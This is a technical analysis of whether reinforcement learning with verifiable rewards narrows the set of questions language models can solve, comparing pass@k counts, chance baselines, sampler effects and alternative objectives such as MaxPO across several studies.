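Training on well-chosen tasks can teach a model to solve puzzles that its base model failed on every attempt. To measure the effect of more ordinary training, researchers sample the base and trained models many times on the same questions and compare which each can solve. In the largest of these comparisons, trained models lose more solvable questions than they gain, even though they succeed more often on a single attempt.

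### Counts of gained and lost questions

Wu and colleagues compared eight trained models with the base models they were trained from. They counted a question as solved by a model if at least one of the model's sampled responses passed the check. Each question falls into one of four categories: preservation (both models solve it), expansion (only the trained model does), shrinkage (only the base model does), or out of support (neither does).

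The questions come from six mathematics benchmarks and from tests of factual recall, logic, language, science and programming. Models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters had 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. The 14-billion-parameter models had half as many. OVR, which reasons about images, had 8,192 attempts at visual mathematics problems. OLMo-2 had 256 attempts at the six mathematics benchmarks.

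| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OVR 7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |
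| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. The second version of ProRL solved 2,436 of the 3,404 questions, compared with 2,563 for its base model. It lost about 7% of the questions its base model could solve.

Raw counts overstate the imbalance between lost and gained solutions, because a model that already solves most questions has few solutions to gain and many to lose. AceReason-Nemotron 7B and Skywork-OR1 7B share a base model that solved 597 of the 600 problems in four of the mathematics benchmarks, so training could add at most three.

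Rates allow a fairer comparison than counts. In mathematics, ProRL's second version gained 9 of the 136 problems its base model failed (6.6%) and lost 62 of the 1,411 the base model solved (4.4%). In the other subjects, it gained 39 of 705 (5.5%) and lost 113 of 1,152 (9.8%). By this measure, the evidence of narrowing is clearer in the other subjects than in mathematics.

Most of these base models had already learned long-form reasoning through distillation, which trained them to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7B model had a higher pass@k than the same model before distillation at every k they tested. The counts therefore measure what reinforcement learning adds after distillation has already widened the range of problems the models can solve.

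### Three kinds of puzzle

These totals exclude Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles on which Wu and colleagues tested models separately, with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. The table compares ProRL with its base model on three kinds of puzzle: coloring graphs with 20 vertices, counting animals' legs, and computing powers of numbers. Each figure is the share of puzzles solved at least once.

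| Attempts | Graph coloring, base | Graph coloring, ProRL | Leg counting, base | Leg counting, ProRL | Powers, base | Powers, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88.1% | 4% | 28% | 46.5% | 62.4% |
| 16 | 4.4% | 100% | 16% | 30% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| 128 | 24.7% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% | 90.1% |
| 1,024 | 40.6% | 100% | 40% | 30% | 100% | 90.1% |
| 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% | – | – | – | – |

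Graph coloring shows the clearest gain. Almost all of the puzzles count as gained with 16 attempts, but only about 10% do with 4,096.

Going from 512 to 1,024 attempts, the base model solved only about 6% of these graphs that were still unsolved, but the next 1,024 attempts solved 60% of those left. If each graph has a fixed success probability, the second figure should be at most about 12%, because the easier graphs tend to be solved first. Sampling noise or a change in the set-up may explain the jump, and either would make the 90% figure uncertain.

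Leg counting shows the opposite pattern. ProRL starts far ahead, but its score stays at 30% from the second attempt to the 1,024th, apparently because it solves some of these puzzles almost every time and the rest almost never. The base model matches ProRL's score at 128 attempts and then surpasses it.

The powers puzzles provide the strongest evidence of a real loss. The base model solved all of them within 32 attempts, while ProRL failed to solve about a tenth of them in 1,024 attempts. These puzzles were well within the base model's ability, so chance is less likely to explain the change than it would be for questions near the limit of what sampling can detect.

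### How many attempts the base model needs

Yue and colleagues found similar crossings in models trained without prior distillation. On mathematics problems, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark (unrelated to the cybersecurity paper of that name), a 32B base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems that included images.

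The losses also appeared on the training problems, so they are not limited to subjects that the training neglected. In a training run on 2,000 mathematics problems, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

A comparison that stops at a small k can miss the point where the base model overtakes the trained one. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their base models as k grew to 16, the largest value tested, and suggests that the trained Qwen model had acquired new reasoning patterns. On leg counting, ProRL also led at 16 attempts, but its base model overtook it after more than 128.

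Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They also measured the perplexity, under the base model, of 16 trained-model responses to each of two problems. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the base model assigns the tokens high probability on average. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own responses.

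Low perplexity doesn't show that the base model would ever produce such a solution. The earlier solution has twenty choices, each with a probability of 0.3. If it is 1,000 tokens long and the other tokens are certain, its perplexity is only 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. Yet the base model would need about 86 billion samples for a 95% chance of producing it.

*ProRL* argues that the limit appears mainly where the base model was already well trained. If so, gains should be more common outside mathematics. In Wu and colleagues' counts, however, the ProRL model solved a slightly smaller share of its base model's failures outside mathematics than within it. Those non-mathematical benchmarks may differ from the tasks it was trained on. Its training data did include Reasoning Gym, where it made a large gain on graph coloring. It also lost solutions to some puzzles in that collection, so training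 in a domain did not protect every solution within it.

### How much chance alone would change

Chance alone can make a question appear gained or lost when its success probability is close to the smallest that sampling can detect. For example, if each sample had a 1/8,192 chance of success, and we drew two runs of 8,192 samples from the same unchanged model, one run would solve the question and the other would not 47% of the time.

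The size of this effect on a whole benchmark can be estimated from pass@k. For one question with success probability s, the chance that a first run of n samples fails and a second run succeeds is

$$(1-s)^n \left[ 1 - (1-s)^n \right] = \text{pass@}2n - \text{pass@}n$$

If a researcher ran the same model twice on a benchmark, some questions would appear to be gained or lost by chance. On average, the share gained would equal the rise in pass@k when the number of samples doubles, and the share lost would be the same. On leg counting, the base model's score rises from 34% at 512 attempts to 40% at 1,024, so between two runs of 512 attempts each, about 6% of the puzzles would appear to be gained and another 6% lost, without any training.

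ProRL's 48 gains are 1.4% of the questions. Chance alone could account for all of them if doubling the base model's attempts would have solved another 1.4%. That is plausible, because in Boxnet, another Reasoning Gym puzzle, the base model's score rose by 1.3 percentage points between 8,192 and 16,384 attempts.

The direct control would be to sample the base model twice and count the questions that change category. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the set of solved questions varies between draws, but they don't report this control, and Yue and colleagues don't include it in their main results.

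However, chance can't explain most of the net losses. If training changed nothing, each question that switched category would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of a split as uneven as ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses would then be practically zero. For AceReason-Nemotron, it would be about 0.3% at 7B and 1% at 14B. But splits as uneven as those for OLMo-2 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus would occur about 14% and 34% of the time, and OVR's three gains and four losses are no evidence of a difference. These figures assume that questions change category independently.

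### Losses that grow during training

Wu and colleagues also trained ProRL's base model with DAPO for 300 steps and drew 256 responses to each mathematics question every 30 steps. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, the number of lost solutions grew over the run while the number of gained solutions shrank.

| Training step | Gained | Lost | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 88.0% |
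| 30 | 13 | 22 | 86.7% |
| 120 | 13 | 23 | 86.5% |
| 210 | 9 | 44 | 82.8% |
| 300 | 5 | 61 | 79.7% |

A split of 13 to 22 could easily arise by chance, so the count at step 30 may mostly reflect resampling. By step 300, the imbalance is far too large to be due to chance. Gains may fall because training leaves fewer questions that the model solves only some of the time, and only those questions can appear to be gained by chance.

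Some checkpoints showed net gains of one question each on AIME 2025 and the Minerva benchmark, but these gains later disappeared. Gains this small could easily occur by chance. The series of checkpoints is good evidence that losses can accumulate, but it doesn't show that the model briefly acquired new abilities and then lost them.

### Lucky guesses and lenient checks

Some lost solutions may have been lucky guesses. A model that tries many different answers is more likely to hit the right one by luck, and RLVR makes answers less varied. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers in 32 responses and found that it fell in every comparison, from 1.30 to 0.66 nats for ProRL. A base model could therefore solve more questions at large k partly because it guesses more widely.

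Errors in checking have a similar effect. If a checker wrongly accepts one response in 10,000, a question the model can't solve has a 56% chance of counting as solved after 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues recognize this problem. Their checks may accept a correct final answer without examining the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six questions, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Most of these rare successes were therefore genuine, but few questions were checked, and guesses matter more at larger k.

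Programming gives clearer evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On the three programming benchmarks, the first version of ProRL gained 16 problems and lost 37. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so guessing can't explain all the losses. Guessing is a more likely explanation on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the same model gained 3 questions and lost 26.

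### Losses caused by the sampler

The main comparisons by Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95, which give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. If a model has only two options for the next token, top-p sampling alone excludes an option to which the model gives a probability below 5%. If the software applies the temperature first, that threshold rises to 14.6%.

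A small change in the model can therefore look like a complete loss. If a solution needs a token with a probability of 15%, the sampler chooses it about 5% of the time. If training lowers the token's probability to 14%, the sampler never chooses it, so no number of attempts will produce the solution. A small improvement that crosses the same threshold can look like a discovery. The threshold might also explain why ProRL's scores on leg counting and powers stay flat as attempts increase.

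Yue and colleagues tested whether reduced randomness explains the losses. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the gap. Raising the temperature doesn't restore the original probabilities of particular solutions.

### Supervised training and other objectives

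A comparison on a single base model shows that further training does not always cause losses this large. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with DAPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, drawing 256 responses to each question. On AIME 2024, the supervised model solved as many problems as the base model, and the DAPO model solved one more. The table covers the other five benchmarks, which have 1,517 questions in total.

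| Training | Gained | Lost | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 97 | 46 | 78.2% | 99.0% | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| DAPO | 45 | 110 | 85.0% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 55.2% |

DAPO produced more accurate single responses than supervised training but narrower coverage. The difference in coverage fits the idea that written solutions can supply something the model's own samples lack. But the DAPO model lost more than twice as many questions as the supervised model, and a lack of new information doesn't explain those extra losses.

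Changing the reward objective can also improve coverage. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, trained models to maximize the best reward among K responses instead of the average reward of one. Their method, MaxPO, gives response i the advantage

$$A_i = u_i - v_i$$

where $u_i$ is the average best reward over all sets of K rollouts from the group that include response i, and $v_i$ is the average over all sets of K that exclude it. A correct response therefore earns a large advantage only if the other rollouts would often fail without it.

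In a group of eight rollouts with K = 2, a correct response has an advantage of 1 if it is the only correct one and 0.29 if four are correct. If seven are correct, every advantage is zero because any two rollouts include a success. With an ordinary baseline, the average of the other seven rewards, a correct response has advantages of 1, 0.57 and 0.14 in these three cases. MaxPO thus gives less weight to questions that the model already solves often.

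Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with each of four methods and sampled 1,024 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks. PKPO also optimizes for the best of K responses, but its advantages don't average to zero, which makes its updates noisier. Entropy-Adv rewards uncertainty in the model's choice of tokens.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@256 | Llama-3.2-3B pass@1 | Llama-3.2-3B pass@256 |
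|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7% | 69.3% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Entropy-Adv | 38.4% | 70.9% | 22.1% | 63.1% |
| PKPO | 37.2% | 70.6% | 20.1% | 63.5% |
| MaxPO | 39.9% | 74.3% | 21.8% | 65.0% |

Compared with GRPO, MaxPO raised the Qwen model's pass@256 by five points and lowered its pass@1 by less than one. More than half of the five-point gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems but counts as much as each of the other benchmarks. MaxPO also led on the other four by two to four points. Increasing K from 2 to 4 raised pass@256 further but lowered pass@1.

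Takashiro and colleagues also sorted the questions for each training method into the four categories of Wu and colleagues. The methods started from the same model, so differences between them reflect the training objective and variation between runs. MaxPO had a higher pass@256 than GRPO, which means it covered more questions. It could have done so by losing fewer of the base model's solutions, by finding new ones, or both.

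### Why training loses solutions

As shown earlier, the ideal RLVR update under a KL penalty cannot lower pass@k for any k, so the losses must come from how actual training departs from that update. This argument assumes that each model samples from its full distribution, so it doesn't strictly cover evaluations that use top-p and a lower temperature.

In a tabular policy, training on a question's own rollouts can't make that question unsolvable either. A single GRPO step never lowers the score of a correct response or raises that of a wrong one, so the success probability can't fall. Sampling noise can still cause one correct solution to displace another, but the question remains solvable. It can become unsolvable only if responses share something, such as an opening token or network parameters.

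When Wei and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the models followed instructions more successfully on average but could solve fewer prompts. This is the most direct evidence that shared parameters matter. The table shows the change in percentage points for two models on two instruction-following benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Change in pass@1 | Change in prompts solved within 32 attempts |
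|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

After training, the models solved some of the prompts they had previously solved only on some attempts every time, and failed others every time. Training included none of these prompts, so the change can't have come from rewards on them or from a shortage of successful rollouts on them. Wei and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but all four comparisons show the same shift.

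Losses like these can also limit later training. Wei and colleagues also reversed the order, training a model on instructions first and then on mathematics. When the mathematics training began, 65.6% of the mathematics prompts failed on all 32 attempts, and 33.6% had a mixture of successes and failures. After 20 steps, some prompts had recovered, and the share that always failed had dropped to 50.8%. But only 1.6% still had mixed results, which left GRPO with little to learn from even though about half the prompts remained unsolved.

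The model may still contain the lost solutions but rarely produce them. The earlier experiment with forced openings suggests that at least some of the loss in mathematics came from a change in how responses began. It is unclear whether the same change explains why ProRL lost some questions.

Another explanation is that training reinforces common solutions until they crowd out rare ones. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues support this, since pass@256 fell most when they trained only on successes. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, as expected if larger groups include more rare successes, but the trained model still fell behind its base model at large k.

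However, concentration on fewer answers doesn't reliably predict how many questions a model loses. Skywork-OR1 7B and AceReason-Nemotron 7B started from the same model, and Skywork's final answers were slightly more varied on average. Yet Skywork lost 86 questions and AceReason lost 56. Wu and colleagues point out that comparing complete training recipes can't identify which component causes the losses. That would require experiments that change one component at a time.

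The few experiments that changed only the KL penalty don't suggest an easy remedy. Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and found a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128. Wei and colleagues tried coefficients of up to 0.12 while training a mathematics model to follow instructions. The strongest penalty largely preserved the model's accuracy in mathematics but produced the smallest improvement in following instructions.
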